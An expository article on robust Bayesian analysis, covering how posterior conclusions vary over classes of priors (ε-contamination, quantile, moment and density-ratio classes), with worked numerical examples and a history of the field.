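# Robust Bayesian analysis and the sensitivity of the posterior to the choice of prior

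## What does robust Bayesian analysis ask?

Robust Bayesian analysis, also called Bayesian sensitivity analysis, examines how much the result of a Bayesian calculation depends on choices the analyst could reasonably have made differently. James Berger, in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* (1994), defined it as "the study of the sensitivity of Bayesian answers to uncertain inputs". Most of the work concerns one input, the prior, which is the probability distribution an analyst gives to an unknown quantity before using the data. Two people with the same data and model can reach different conclusions because they began with different priors. This is a traditional objection to Bayesian methods, and Ríos Insua and Ruggeri, in the collection *Robust Bayesian Analysis* (2000), present the subject as a way to overcome it.

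### Bayes' rule and a running example

Ruggeri's lecture slides *Bayesian Robustness* begin with a medical test that is positive for 95% of patients who have a certain disease and negative for 90% of those who do not. Before the test, a physician thinks a patient has the disease with probability 1%. The patient then tests positive. The probability of being ill and testing positive is 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, and the probability of being healthy and testing positive is 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.099. The physician should now put the probability of disease at 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.099), or about 8.8%.

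That calculation contains every part of Bayes' rule. The 1% is the prior. The numbers 0.95 and 0.10 make up the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data, read as a function of the unknown quantity. The total, 0.1085, is the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. The 8.8% is the posterior, the probability after combining the prior and likelihood. If the physician had started at 10%, the same positive result from the same test would have given a posterior of 0.095/0.185, or 51%.

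Often the unknown is a number θ. The prior is then a density π(θ), and Bayes' rule for data x reads

p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) π(θ) / m(x), where m(x) = ∫ p(x | θ) π(θ) dθ.

Here p(x | θ) is the likelihood and m(x) the marginal likelihood. Suppose an instrument measures θ with a normally distributed error of variance 1. The analyst's prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, and the instrument shows x = 1.5. Berger and Anthony O'Hagan used this example in 1988. Multiplying prior and likelihood gives a curve proportional to

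exp(−(1.5 − θ)²/2) × exp(−θ²/4),

which is again a normal density. Its precision (one divided by the variance) is the sum of the two precisions, 1 + 1/2 = 3/2, so its variance is 2/3. Its mean is the average of the measurement and the prior mean, weighted by precision: (1 × 1.5 + 1/2 × 0)/(3/2) = 1. The posterior is therefore normal with mean 1 and variance 2/3. The prior has moved the estimate a third of the way from the measurement back to zero.

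The analyst can use the posterior to compute whatever the problem requires. A credible interval is an interval to which the posterior gives a stated probability; the central 95% interval here runs from −0.60 to 2.60. To predict a second measurement with the same instrument, the analyst uses the posterior predictive distribution, which averages the model over the posterior. Its mean is 1, and its variance is 2/3 + 1 = 5/3, the sum of the posterior variance of θ and the error variance of the new measurement. Its central 95% interval runs from −1.53 to 3.53. The marginal likelihood is 0.158, the height at 1.5 of a normal density with mean 0 and variance 3. In estimation, it only rescales the product of prior and likelihood so that the total probability is 1.

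### Why a single prior is hard to defend

All of this assumed a normal prior with variance 2. *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval* (Sivaganesan, 1993) describes how analysts in practice choose a prior that has a convenient formula and matches a few features that an expert can easily state. Many other distributions match the same features. Robust Bayesian analysis asks which conclusions still hold under other priors that are consistent with the available knowledge. Berger went further in 1986, writing that an answer is good only if any reasonable model and prior would give roughly the same one. *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics* (Lavine, 1987) took that passage as a starting point.

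Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, point out that the founders of modern Bayesian theory had reservations about the strict view that a person's prior states their beliefs exactly, which would leave robust analysis nothing to investigate. Bruno de Finetti thought any initial opinion "only vaguely acceptable" and wanted to know what happens when it changes within a reasonable neighbourhood. Leonard Savage wrote of an "aura of vagueness" around many judgements of probability. Berger argued on practical grounds that nobody can state a prior without error, least of all in a finite amount of time.

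### One expert, two priors

An example from Berger's 1985 textbook, which Ruggeri reproduces, shows how much the posterior can depend on the part of a prior that an expert leaves unstated. An instrument again measures θ with variance 1. The expert believes that θ is as likely to lie below 0 as above it, that half the probability lies between the quartiles −1 and 1, and that the distribution is symmetric with a single peak. Two priors that fit this description are a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2.19, and a Cauchy distribution with centre 0 and scale 1, a bell-shaped curve that falls off much more slowly far from its centre. The posterior means are as follows.

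| Observation x | Posterior mean, Cauchy prior | Posterior mean, normal prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.27 | 1.37 |
| 4.5 | 4.09 | 3.09 |
| 10 | 9.80 | 6.87 |

The choice of prior hardly matters when x is near the centre of the priors. At x = 4.5, the two estimates differ by one standard deviation of the measurement. At x = 10, the 95% credible interval under the normal prior runs from 5.24 to 8.49, which excludes the estimate under the Cauchy prior, even though the expert could have accepted either prior.

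The difference comes from the tails, the regions far from the centre. Both priors give probability one half to values of θ beyond ±1, but the Cauchy prior gives about 6% to values beyond ±10, while the normal prior gives them about one chance in 70 billion. Asking someone only for the median and quartiles of their prior would not reveal this difference.

The tails of the prior affect the estimate through the slope of the log-prior. The posterior density peaks where the slope of the log-likelihood, x − θ, cancels the slope of the log-prior, so for positive x the peak lies below x by the steepness of the log-prior at that point. For the normal prior this steepness is θ/2.19, which grows without limit, so the correction grows in proportion to the observation. John D. Cook's *Robust prior illustration* gives the general result that the posterior mean under a normal prior is a fixed fraction of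 the observation, which here is 2.19/3.19, or 69%. For the Cauchy prior the steepness is 2θ/(1 + θ²), which reaches its maximum of 1 at θ = 1 and then declines towards zero. Near θ = 10 it is about 0.2, which is why the estimate for x = 10 is 9.80. Close to zero the Cauchy log-prior is steeper than the normal one, so the Cauchy prior gives the smaller estimate at x = 1.

Statisticians often call flat-tailed priors such as the Cauchy "robust" because their influence fades when the data lie far from the prior's centre, but the Cauchy prior is not necessarily the right one here. If the expert had firm physical grounds for thinking that θ cannot exceed 5, a reading of 10 would point to a faulty instrument, and an estimate of 9.80 would be badly wrong. Choosing between the two priors means deciding in advance how to interpret a very surprising observation, which the expert has not done.

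An observation of 10 is a case of prior-data conflict, in which the data are surprising under the prior, and the prior and likelihood favour very different parameter values. The surprise can be measured using the distribution for x that the prior and model imply before the measurement. Under the normal prior, this distribution has variance 3.19 and standard deviation 1.79, so an observation of 10 is 5.6 standard deviations from the centre, while an observation of 1 is about half a standard deviation away. The running example contains no conflict, since 1.5 is less than one standard deviation (1.73) from zero.

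Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for prior-data conflict*, distinguish prior-data conflict from misspecification, in which no parameter value makes the model match the process that produced the data. In a conflict, some values of θ fit the data well, but the prior gives them little probability. Enough further data can overcome a conflict but not misspecification, which only a change of model can repair.

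Normal priors make conflicts between prior and data easy to miss. The blog post *It's not "prior-data conflict"* considers a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and a likelihood centred at 10, also with standard deviation 1. The posterior is normal, with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.7. It is narrower than either the prior or the likelihood, and its centre is very improbable under each of them alone. Its width would have been the same if the prior and data had agreed perfectly. The post argues against the term "prior-data conflict" because the clash is between two models, one for the parameter and one for the data. The objection is fair, since a likelihood also rests on assumptions, but the older term is still in common use.

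### Three ways to vary the prior

Ruggeri distinguishes three approaches. The informal one is to repeat the analysis with a few priors and compare the answers. In the running example, the posterior mean is 1 under the base prior (the prior the analyst starts with), 0.75 if the prior variance is 1, and 1.2 if it is 4. The check is quick, but it covers only the priors the analyst thought of. With x = 10, the same three normal priors give 6.67, 5 and 8, and an analyst who tried only those would not learn that a Cauchy prior gives 9.80.

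Global sensitivity analysis replaces the handful of priors with a whole class, written Γ, and looks for the smallest and largest values of a posterior quantity over that class. The difference between them is called the range. If Γ contains every normal prior with mean 0 and variance between 1 and 4, the range of the posterior mean in the running example is 1.2 − 0.75 = 0.45. A class can also be much wider, such as every distribution with median 0 and quartiles ±1. When the range is small, the conclusion holds for every prior in Γ. When it is large, Ruggeri advises questioning the expert further to narrow the class, or collecting more data. If neither is possible, the analyst can report the range alongside the preferred value.

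Local sensitivity analysis measures how fast the answer changes when the base prior changes slightly. If v is the variance of the normal prior in the running example, the posterior mean is 1.5v/(1 + v), and its derivative at v = 2 is 1.5/9, or about 0.17. Raising the variance from 2 to 2.1 therefore raises the estimate by a little under 0.02. Derivatives usually take much less computation than ranges, but they describe only the effects of small changes to the base prior.

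An analyst could vary the likelihood in the same ways, or the loss function, which assigns a penalty to each possible error in an estimate. Ruggeri gives several reasons why most researchers have varied the prior instead. The prior is the controversial part of the Bayesian approach, and varying it makes the computations easier. Many analysts report the posterior mean, which is the best estimate when the penalty grows with the square of the error, so they have already chosen a loss function and don't need a class of them. Classes of likelihoods are also hard to interpret. Watson and Holmes mention one reason, which is that changing the likelihood changes what the prior means. For example, an expert can have an opinion about θ when it is the mean of a normal distribution, but that opinion may not carry over to a Cauchy distribution, which has no mean and where θ is only the centre.

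Convenience is a weak reason for leaving the likelihood fixed, though, and a calculation by N. D. Shyamalkumar, which Ruggeri also reproduces, shows how much the answer can depend on it. The base prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the class allows a 10% admixture of any distribution that is symmetric with a single peak at zero. The observation is 6. With a normal likelihood of variance 1, the posterior mean ranges from 2.87 to 5.87 over the class. With a Cauchy likelihood that has the same median and quartiles, it ranges from 0.33 to 2.88, so the two ranges barely overlap. Under a flat-tailed likelihood, a distant observation is probably an outlier and has less influence on the posterior, much as a flat-tailed prior has less influence when the observation is far from its centre. A study that varied only the prior would have missed about half of the combined range.

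### How the field developed

The idea that vague knowledge calls for a set of priors goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who wrote on it from the 1950s. In 1973 Peter Huber worked out the range of a posterior probability over the ε-contamination class, which contains every mixture of a base prior with a small share ε of some other distribution. In 1981 DeRobertis and Hartigan studied priors whose densities lie between two given curves. Sivaganesan credits a long 1984 essay by Berger with reviving Good's idea and laying the foundations of the robust Bayesian view. Much technical work followed, including *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors* (Berger and Berliner, 1986), which restricted the contaminating distributions to more believable shapes. Berger reviewed the results in 1990 and 1994, and researchers held workshops in Milan in 1992 and Rimini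 in 1995.

Interest in robust Bayesian analysis was already falling by the time Ríos Insua and Ruggeri's volume appeared in 2000. Watson and Holmes put the active period between the 1980s and the mid-1990s and attribute its end mainly to the arrival of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of simulation methods that produce draws from the posterior. These methods let statisticians fit far more flexible models, which eased the old worry that a convenient model was too restrictive. The existing techniques for robustness also did not fit well with simulation. *Robust Inference with Variational Bayes* (2015) quotes one of the field's founders on the irony that MCMC made robustness checks more necessary, because the new models had so many parts that analysts could choose priors for them only "in a very casual fashion". Ruggeri also acknowledges that the field produced few applications and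 little software, and that mathematical convenience often dictated the choice of classes of priors.

The recent revival builds on simulation. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, observe that empirical papers seldom report a sensitivity analysis, and suspect that the cause is a lack of tools that fit current practice. They cite an estimate of more than a hundred thousand active users of general-purpose Bayesian software, many of whom accept its default priors. Their R package, priorsense, uses the draws from a single fit to estimate the effect of a slightly stronger or weaker prior. For models that are slow to run, *A Bayesian computer model analysis of Robust Bayesian analyses* (2017) builds a fast statistical approximation of the whole Bayesian analysis and uses it to explore many priors and likelihoods.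 It also argues that there is little reason to trust the results of a model that is too slow for a sensitivity check, although slowness is the usual excuse for skipping one. In economics, *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* reviews methods based on sets of priors, including their use for models whose parameters the data cannot narrow to a single value.

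## How far can a conclusion move when the prior ranges over a whole class?

Global sensitivity analysis measures how far a conclusion can move by finding the range of a posterior quantity as the prior varies over a class Γ. *Likelihood distortion and Bayesian local robustness* (2024) says the most explored problem in the literature is the search for classes of priors that yield such ranges. The range is easy to find when Γ contains only normal priors that differ in variance, because the analyst varies a single number, and harder to find when Γ contains priors of every shape.

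Suppose the analyst wants the posterior expectation of some function h(θ). Taking h(θ) = θ gives the posterior mean. Taking h(θ) = 1 inside a set C and 0 outside it gives the posterior probability of C. Under a prior π the expectation is

E(h | x) = ∫ h(θ) p(x | θ) π(θ) dθ / ∫ p(x | θ) π(θ) dθ.

The marginal likelihood in the denominator changes with the prior, so it can't be treated as a fixed normalizing constant. The integrals in the numerator and denominator are each linear in π, so an equal mixture of two priors gives the average of their two integrals. Their ratio is not linear, and most methods in this area are designed to work around that nonlinearity.

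### Bounds for a contaminated prior

The standard case is the ε-contamination class, which contains priors of the form π = (1 − ε)π0 + εq, where π0 is the base prior and q is the contamination. Berger and Berliner interpret ε as the amount of error in the base prior that the analyst considers possible. With ε = 0.1 and no restriction on q, 90% of the prior mass follows π0 and the other 10% can be distributed in any way.

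The posterior under such a prior is also a mixture of the posteriors under π0 and q, as *Model selection and sensitivity analysis for sequence pattern models* (2008) points out. The weight on the posterior under π0 is (1 − ε)m0 / ((1 − ε)m0 + εm_q), where m0 and m_q are the marginal likelihoods under π0 and q. If the observation is more probable under q than under π0, the weight on the posterior under q is therefore larger than ε.

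Take the simplest contamination, a point mass, which puts all its probability on one value t. Define

w(t) = ε p(x | t) / ((1 − ε) m0).

This is the posterior odds that θ came from the contamination and not from the base prior. If μ0 is the posterior expectation of h under π0, the expectation under the contaminated prior is

(μ0 + w(t) h(t)) / (1 + w(t)).

No other contamination can move the posterior expectation further than the best point mass. Let r be the largest value the formula takes for any t. Then μ0 + w(t)h(t) ≤ r(1 + w(t)) for every t. Any distribution q is an average of point masses, so averaging both sides over t shows that the posterior expectation with contamination q is also at most r. The same argument with the signs reversed covers the smallest value. We can therefore find both extremes by searching over the single number t instead of over all probability distributions.

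For the posterior probability of a set C, the best t is easy to find. To make C as improbable as possible, the contamination should add nothing to the numerator and as much as possible to the denominator, so it belongs at the point outside C where the likelihood is highest. Write P0(C | x) for the probability of C under the base posterior and L for that highest likelihood. The lower bound is

P0(C | x) / (1 + εL / ((1 − ε) m0)).

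To make C as probable as possible, the contamination belongs at the point of highest likelihood inside C, where it adds the same amount to numerator and denominator. If U is the likelihood there and u = εU / ((1 − ε) m0), the upper bound is

(P0(C | x) + u) / (1 + u).

These are the closed-form bounds that *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* credits to Huber.

In the running example, x = 1.5, the base posterior is normal with mean 1 and variance 2/3, and m0 = 0.158. The 95% credible interval runs from −0.60 to 2.60. The likelihood peaks at 1.5, so its highest value outside the interval is just beyond 2.60, where L = 0.218. With ε = 0.1, the lower bound is 0.95/(1 + 0.153) = 0.82. Inside the interval the likelihood reaches its peak of 0.399, so u = 0.280 and the upper bound is 1.23/1.28 = 0.96. The interval's posterior probability, reported as 0.95, could therefore be anywhere from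 0.82 to 0.96. It can fall much further than it can rise because only 5% of the base posterior probability lies outside the interval.

The lower bound falls from 0.94 to 0.71 when ε, the error the analyst allows for in the prior, rises from 1% to 20%.

The posterior mean varies less. A contamination at t pulls the mean towards t, but the pull weakens as t moves away from the data because the likelihood falls. The mean ranges from 0.91, with the contamination at about t = 0.17, to 1.22, with the contamination at t = 2.37. This range of 0.31 is well under half the posterior standard deviation of 0.82. *Range of posterior measures for priors with arbitrary contaminations* (1988) covers the posterior mean and variance for normal and Poisson likelihoods.

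An analyst could also look for a robust credible region, which *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* describes as a set to which every posterior in the class gives at least the stated probability. For the running example, the shortest 95% interval of this kind runs from roughly −0.7 to 3.6. Its width is about 4.28, against 3.20 for the ordinary credible interval and 3.92 for 1.5 ± 1.96, the interval an analyst would report after ignoring the prior. In this example, guarding against every possible 10% error in the prior widens the interval by more than the prior had narrowed it.

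### Surprising data widen the range

If the instrument instead shows x = 4, the same base prior gives a normal posterior with mean 2.67 and variance 2/3, and a 95% credible interval from 1.07 to 4.27. The interval is as wide as before, and nothing in the base analysis indicates a problem. But over the class of priors, the posterior probability of this interval ranges from 0.26 to 0.99.

The likelihood just outside the interval, at 4.27, is 0.385, while the marginal likelihood under the base prior has dropped from 0.158 to 0.016. A contamination at 4.27 makes the observation 24 times as probable as the base prior does, so prior odds of 1 to 9 become posterior odds of about 2.7 to 1. The contamination then has 73% of the posterior probability, all of it outside the interval. The posterior mean now ranges from 2.48 to 4.13.

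Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, notes that classes built around a base prior generally give less precise conclusions when the data and prior conflict. This is an advantage of such classes, since the ordinary credible interval does not show the conflict.

A small marginal likelihood also weakens a more general bound. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Sprungk, 2019) bounds the change in the whole posterior distribution, whereas the range follows one chosen quantity. It measures the change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If Z is the marginal likelihood, rescaled so that the likelihood never exceeds 1, the distance between two posteriors is at most 2/Z times the distance between their priors. In the running example Z is 0.40, so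 moving the prior by a distance of 0.1 can change no posterior probability by more than about 0.5. At x = 4, Z is 0.04 and the bound for the same shift exceeds 1, so it excludes nothing.

### Contaminations with a single peak

The worst cases above come from strange priors. To bring the probability of the interval down to 0.82, the expert would have to put a tenth of the prior on a single value just beyond 2.60, the value that lowers that probability most, before the interval had been calculated. Ruggeri lists the class of all contaminations among those for which the range is easy to compute but useless. A natural restriction is to admit only contaminations with a single peak at the same place as the base prior's. Sivaganesan and Berger (1989), in *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations*, derived the ranges of the posterior mean, the posterior variance and the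 probability of a set for these contaminations, and also for those that are symmetric as well.

The averaging argument still works for densities with a single peak at 0, because any such density is a mixture of uniform distributions that each have one end at 0. The extreme contamination is therefore one of these uniform distributions, and the analyst only has to search for its other end, z. The following ranges use the running example's base prior and ε = 0.1.

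| Posterior quantity | Any contamination | Single peak at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1.5: probability of the 95% interval | 0.82 to 0.96 | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| x = 1.5: mean | 0.91 to 1.22 | 0.91 to 1.09 |
| x = 4: probability of the 95% interval | 0.26 to 0.99 | 0.77 to 0.97 |
| x = 4: mean | 2.48 to 4.13 | 2.57 to 3.35 |

At x = 1.5 the lower bound on the interval's probability rises from 0.82 to 0.94. The least favourable contamination is now uniform between 0 and about 4, and most of the likelihood it covers lies inside the credible interval, so it cannot lower the interval's probability much. The lower end of the range for the mean hardly moves, because the contamination that pulls the mean down most was already close to the peak. At x = 4 the restricted ranges are much narrower than the unrestricted ones but still wide, so odd priors alone do not explain the sensitivity under conflict.

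In 1993 Sivaganesan worked with a somewhat larger class, which requires the complete prior, but not the contamination itself, to have a single peak in the right place. The extreme priors then equal (1 − ε)π0 except on one or two intervals, where they are flat. For the base prior used here and ε = 0.1, Sivaganesan's paper puts the probability of the 95% interval between 0.945 and 0.951 when x = 1, and between 0.861 and 0.963 when x = 3. These ranges are too narrow because the printed formula divides the base prior's contribution by ε but not the contamination's, which understates the contamination's effect. A direct calculation using priors with the same kind of flat intervals gives about 0.91 to 0.96 for x = 1 and 0.79 to 0.97 for x = 3. The qualitative conclusion still holds, since these ranges are narrower than the 0.86 to 0.96 and 0.55 to 0.97 that arbitrary contaminations would give.

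### Linearisation

The averaging argument requires every member of the class to be a mixture of simple pieces. Michael Lavine's linearisation method covers a much wider variety of classes. Sivaganesan (1996), in *Asymptotics of Some Local and Global Robustness Measures*, uses it to study how the ranges behave as data accumulate, and cites a 1993 paper by Lavine, Wasserman and Wolpert for the algorithm.

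The idea is to stop asking for the largest ratio and ask instead whether any prior pushes the ratio above a given number r. Since the marginal likelihood is positive, the expectation of h exceeds r exactly when

∫ (h(θ) − r) p(x | θ) π(θ) dθ > 0.

The left side is linear in π, and the awkward denominator has gone. The procedure for the upper bound is as follows.

1. Choose a trial value r.
2. Find the largest value of the integral over all priors in Γ.
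3. If this maximum is positive, some prior in the class gives an expectation above r, so raise r. If it is negative, no prior reaches r, so lower it.
4. Stop when the maximum is zero. That r is the upper bound.

The maximum falls steadily as r rises, so it crosses zero once, and a simple search will find where. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the lower bound.

For the posterior mean in the running example, with any contamination allowed, the quantity in step 2 is

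0.9 × m0 × (1 − r) + 0.1 × max over t of (t − r) p(1.5 | t).

At r = 1 the first term vanishes and the second is 0.038, so the upper bound is above 1. At r = 1.3 the terms are −0.043 and 0.029, so the upper bound is below 1.3. A quick way to choose the next r is to compute the posterior mean under the prior that achieved the maximum. At r = 1 that prior has its contamination at t = 2.28 and gives a posterior mean of 1.219. At r = 1.219 the best t is 2.37 and the mean is 1.220, and further steps don't change the third decimal place.

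The choice of class matters in step 2. If conditions such as fixed quantiles define the class, the step is a linear programming problem, which standard software can solve. Sivaganesan notes that if the contamination must lie between two given curves, the maximising density follows the upper curve on some set of values and the lower curve everywhere else, so the analyst only has to find that set.

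### Many parameters

Step 2 gets harder as the number of unknown parameters grows, because it requires finding the highest point of (h(θ) − r) p(x | θ) over all of them, and this function may have many peaks. A grid with 100 points on each axis needs 10,000 evaluations for two parameters and 10²⁰ for ten. The analyst must repeat the search for each trial value of r and each quantity of interest. The formula also needs the marginal likelihood m0, an integral over all the parameters that the usual simulation methods do not produce as a by-product.

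The ranges also widen as the number of unknowns grows. Suppose an analyst repeats the running example for ten unknowns, each with one measurement of 1.5, and allows a 10% contamination of their joint prior. For one unknown, the peak of the likelihood is 2.5 times m0. For ten, it is 2.5^10, or about 10,000, times the joint marginal likelihood. A point mass near the peak therefore outweighs the base prior in the posterior, even if it is well away from the peak in one coordinate. The posterior mean of the first unknown ranged from 0.91 to 1.22 when it was alone, but now ranges from −1.4 to 4.3, although the data about it are the same.

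Ho (2023), in *Global robust Bayesian analysis in large models*, bounds posterior means and quantiles over all priors within a given relative entropy of the original, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Ho computes the bounds with a simulation method called sequential Monte Carlo and approximates the likelihood and the quantity of interest. The difficulty of the computation varies by model. *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* argues that in the structural vector autoregressions it examines, which are models of how several economic series respond to shocks, the set of posterior values is no harder to compute than derivatives.

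### Letting the data choose the prior

A range does not give the analyst a single number to use. Berger and Berliner's paper gave more space to a second proposal, to pick one prior from the class and continue with an ordinary Bayesian analysis. They choose the prior under which the observed data have the highest marginal likelihood, called the type-II maximum likelihood prior. *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* treats this as equivalent to empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior from the data, and contrasts it with applying Bayes' rule to every prior in the class.

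For the ε-contamination class with no restriction on q, the marginal likelihood (1 − ε)m0 + εm_q is highest when q puts all its mass where the likelihood peaks, which in the running example is the measurement, x = 1.5. With q chosen this way, the posterior gives probability 0.22 to θ being exactly 1.5 and has mean 1.11. At x = 4, it gives probability 0.73 to θ being exactly 4 and has mean 3.65.

The objection is that this uses the data twice, first to decide where the prior should put its spare probability and then to update that prior. A prior written down before the measurement would not have put a tenth of its probability on exactly the value observed. The resulting posterior is overconfident. Its variance at x = 4 is 0.52, below the 0.67 of the base posterior, even though the data contradict the base prior.

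Restricting the contamination to a single peak at 0 removes the worst of this. The chosen contamination is uniform from 0 to about 2.2 when x = 1.5, and from 0 to about 5.3 when x = 4, giving posterior means of 1.04 and 3.29. The estimate stays near the base value of 1 when the data agree with the base prior and moves well towards the measurement when they do not, much as it would under a flat-tailed prior. The data are still used twice, though to a lesser degree, because the measurement determines where the uniform distribution ends. To avoid this, an analyst could fix a prior for the endpoint z in advance and average over it, but would then have to justify that prior too.

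## Which priors should the class contain?

The range an analyst reports depends on the class as much as on the data, as the restriction to single-peaked contaminations showed. Pericchi lists four requirements that Berger identified in 1994 for a class of priors. The class should be easy to elicit (obtain by questioning an expert) and interpret, easy to compute with, large enough to reflect the uncertainty about the prior, and extensible to problems with many unknowns.

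The class should be easy to specify and compute with, include the reasonable priors, and exclude absurd ones, but these requirements conflict. An expert can often state a median and quartiles, but these leave the shape of the prior open, so the resulting class is large and includes absurd priors. Conditions on the shape remove the absurd priors but make it harder to find the largest and smallest values of a posterior quantity over the class. A family of priors with a convenient formula is easy to compute with, even when there are many unknowns, but it often leaves out reasonable priors.

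In robust Bayesian analysis, the class should contain only priors the expert could actually hold, so absurd priors do not belong in it. A class meant to represent ignorance can include them as long as its overall bounds are sensible.

### Classes built from an expert's statements

A parametric class keeps one formula for the prior and varies its hyperparameters, the numbers that fix its shape:

Γ = {π(θ; ω) : ω ∈ Ω}.

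The normal priors with mean 0 and variance between 1 and 4 form a parametric class. They all have thin tails, so the class excludes the Cauchy prior, even if it fits the expert's statements well. A parametric class can also include more than the analyst intended. Ruggeri mentions gamma priors, a family for positive quantities, whose shape α and rate β each lie in an interval. If both intervals run from 1 to 4, the prior mean α/β can be anything from 0.25 to 4. Bounding the mean and variance directly avoids this.

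A quantile class fixes or bounds the probabilities of some intervals I₁, …, I_m and leaves everything else free:

Γ = {π : αᵢ ≤ π(Iᵢ) ≤ βᵢ for every i}.

This matches how experts answer questions, but it allows a prior to put all of an interval's probability on one point. Adding a condition on the shape gives the single-peaked quantile class:

Γ_U = {π ∈ Γ : π has a single peak}.

Berger and O'Hagan compared these two classes in 1988 on the running example. They cut the line at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and gave each interval the probability it has under the base prior. Ruggeri reproduces the resulting posterior probabilities.

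| Interval for θ | Prior probability | Posterior, base prior | Posterior, quantile class | Posterior, single-peaked class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below −2 | 0.08 | 0.0001 | 0 to 0.001 | 0 to 0.0002 |
| −2 to −1 | 0.16 | 0.007 | 0.001 to 0.029 | 0.006 to 0.011 |
| −1 to 0 | 0.26 | 0.103 | 0.024 to 0.272 | 0.095 to 0.166 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.26 | 0.390 | 0.208 to 0.600 | 0.322 to 0.447 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.16 | 0.390 | 0.265 to 0.625 | 0.353 to 0.473 |
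| above 2 | 0.08 | 0.110 | 0 to 0.229 | 0 to 0.156 |

The quantile bounds are easy to check by hand. The posterior probability of the interval from 0 to 1 is lowest when the prior puts all of that interval's 0.26 at 0, where the likelihood is lowest within the interval, and puts the probability of every other interval where the likelihood is highest. The interval from 0 to 1 then contributes 0.26 × 0.130 = 0.034 to the marginal likelihood and the others contribute 0.129, so its posterior probability is 0.034/0.163 = 0.21. The opposite arrangement gives the upper bound, 0.60. Both extreme priors consist of six spikes, which no expert would have in mind.

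Requiring a single peak rules out the spikes and cuts the width of this range from 0.39 to 0.13. The requirement helps less above 2, where the lower bound is still 0, because a single-peaked prior can spread the last 8% of its probability so thinly over very large values that almost none of it lies near the measurement.

A moment class fixes averages instead of probabilities:

Γ = {π : ∫ θᵏ π(θ) dθ = a_k for k = 1, …, m}.

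Fixing the mean and variance constrains the posterior poorly, though it may sound more restrictive than fixing a few quantiles. Suppose the mean is 0 and the variance 2, as in the base prior. One prior in this class puts probability 1/2 on each of the points ±1.41, and the measurement of 1.5 moves its mean to 1.37. Another puts 98% on 0 and 1% on each of ±10, and its posterior mean stays almost exactly at 0.

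Arias-Nicolás, Martín and colleagues (2015), in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to an Optimal Replacement Policy for Gas Pipelines*, describe a generalised version that replaces θᵏ with any chosen functions Hᵢ(θ). If each Hᵢ is 1 on an interval and 0 elsewhere, the result is a quantile class. Other choices let experts make judgements about things they can observe, which they usually find easier than judging parameters. In the running example, an expert might say that the instrument will read below 1 with probability 0.72. This restricts the class to priors with ∫ Φ(1 − θ) π(θ) dθ = 0.72, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

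Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, argue that the extreme priors in such classes are not isolated pathologies and that their number grows with the number of data points. They accept that the worst priors depend on the data, "look nasty" and give the observed data very little probability. If they are right, deleting a few of these priors would not be enough, and the analyst would need a condition that excludes them all.

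### Bands around a prior

Another approach starts with two curves and admits whatever lies between them. The density-ratio class of DeRobertis and Hartigan is

Γ = {π : L(θ) ≤ cπ(θ) ≤ U(θ) for some constant c > 0}.

The constant c means that the curves restrict only the relative heights of the prior at different points. This makes the bounds on the posterior probability of a set C simple. The least favourable prior follows L inside C and U outside it, so the lower bound is

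∫_C L(θ) p(x | θ) dθ / (∫_C L(θ) p(x | θ) dθ + ∫_{not C} U(θ) p(x | θ) dθ),

and exchanging L and U gives the upper bound. Take L to be the base prior and U to be twice the base prior. The 95% credible interval then has a posterior probability between 0.95/(0.95 + 2 × 0.05) = 0.905 and 1.90/(1.90 + 0.05) = 0.974.

The calculation uses only the 0.95, so it gives the same answer for x = 4 and x = 1.5. The range does not widen under prior-data conflict because no prior in the class has tails much heavier than the base prior's. The class still contains odd priors, including the least favourable one, whose density doubles abruptly at the ends of the credible interval.

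Pericchi finds many advantages in density-ratio classes but warns that L and U can be very hard to assess. Pericchi and Walley suggested taking L to be an ordinary prior and U a flat line that touches L at its peak, which admits priors with very heavy tails. With the base prior as L, the probability of the 95% interval ranges from 0.78 to 0.97 at x = 1.5, and from 0.12 to more than 0.99 at x = 4. The range now widens when the data conflict with the prior, but the class is much larger.

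A distribution band restricts the cumulative probability Π(θ), the prior probability of values up to θ:

Γ = {π : Π_l(θ) ≤ Π(θ) ≤ Π_u(θ) for every θ}.

An analyst might allow a prior's cumulative probability Π to differ from the base prior's by at most 0.05 at every point. A prior in this class can still put 10% of its probability on a single value, because Π can jump there from 0.05 below the base prior's cumulative probability to 0.05 above it.

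How the permitted error scales with an event's probability also matters, especially for rare events. Ruggeri compares several neighbourhoods of a base prior. An expert who accepts "a 10% error" could mean either of two kinds. For an event with base probability 1%, a 10% contamination allows any probability from 0.9% to 10.9%, while a neighbourhood that limits the error to 10% of the event's own probability allows only 0.9% to 1.1%.

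### Several unknowns

Most of these classes become harder to use as the number of unknowns grows. Pericchi judges quantile classes not sensible in higher dimensions without conditions on the shape, and those conditions make them less tractable. Bose, in *Bayesian robustness with shape-constrained priors and mixture priors*, found the same obstacle for density-ratio classes restricted to symmetric, single-peaked priors, whose results did not generalise well to several parameters. Bose turned to mixture classes, which average a family of simple densities over an unknown distribution g:

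Γ = {π : π(θ) = ∫ π(θ | α) g(α) dα, g ∈ G}.

The simple densities might be uniform on rectangles or spheres. Mixtures of smooth densities contain no spikes, but a loosely chosen G still allows priors with many separate peaks. According to Bose, the main difficulty is turning what an expert knows into a suitable mixture class.

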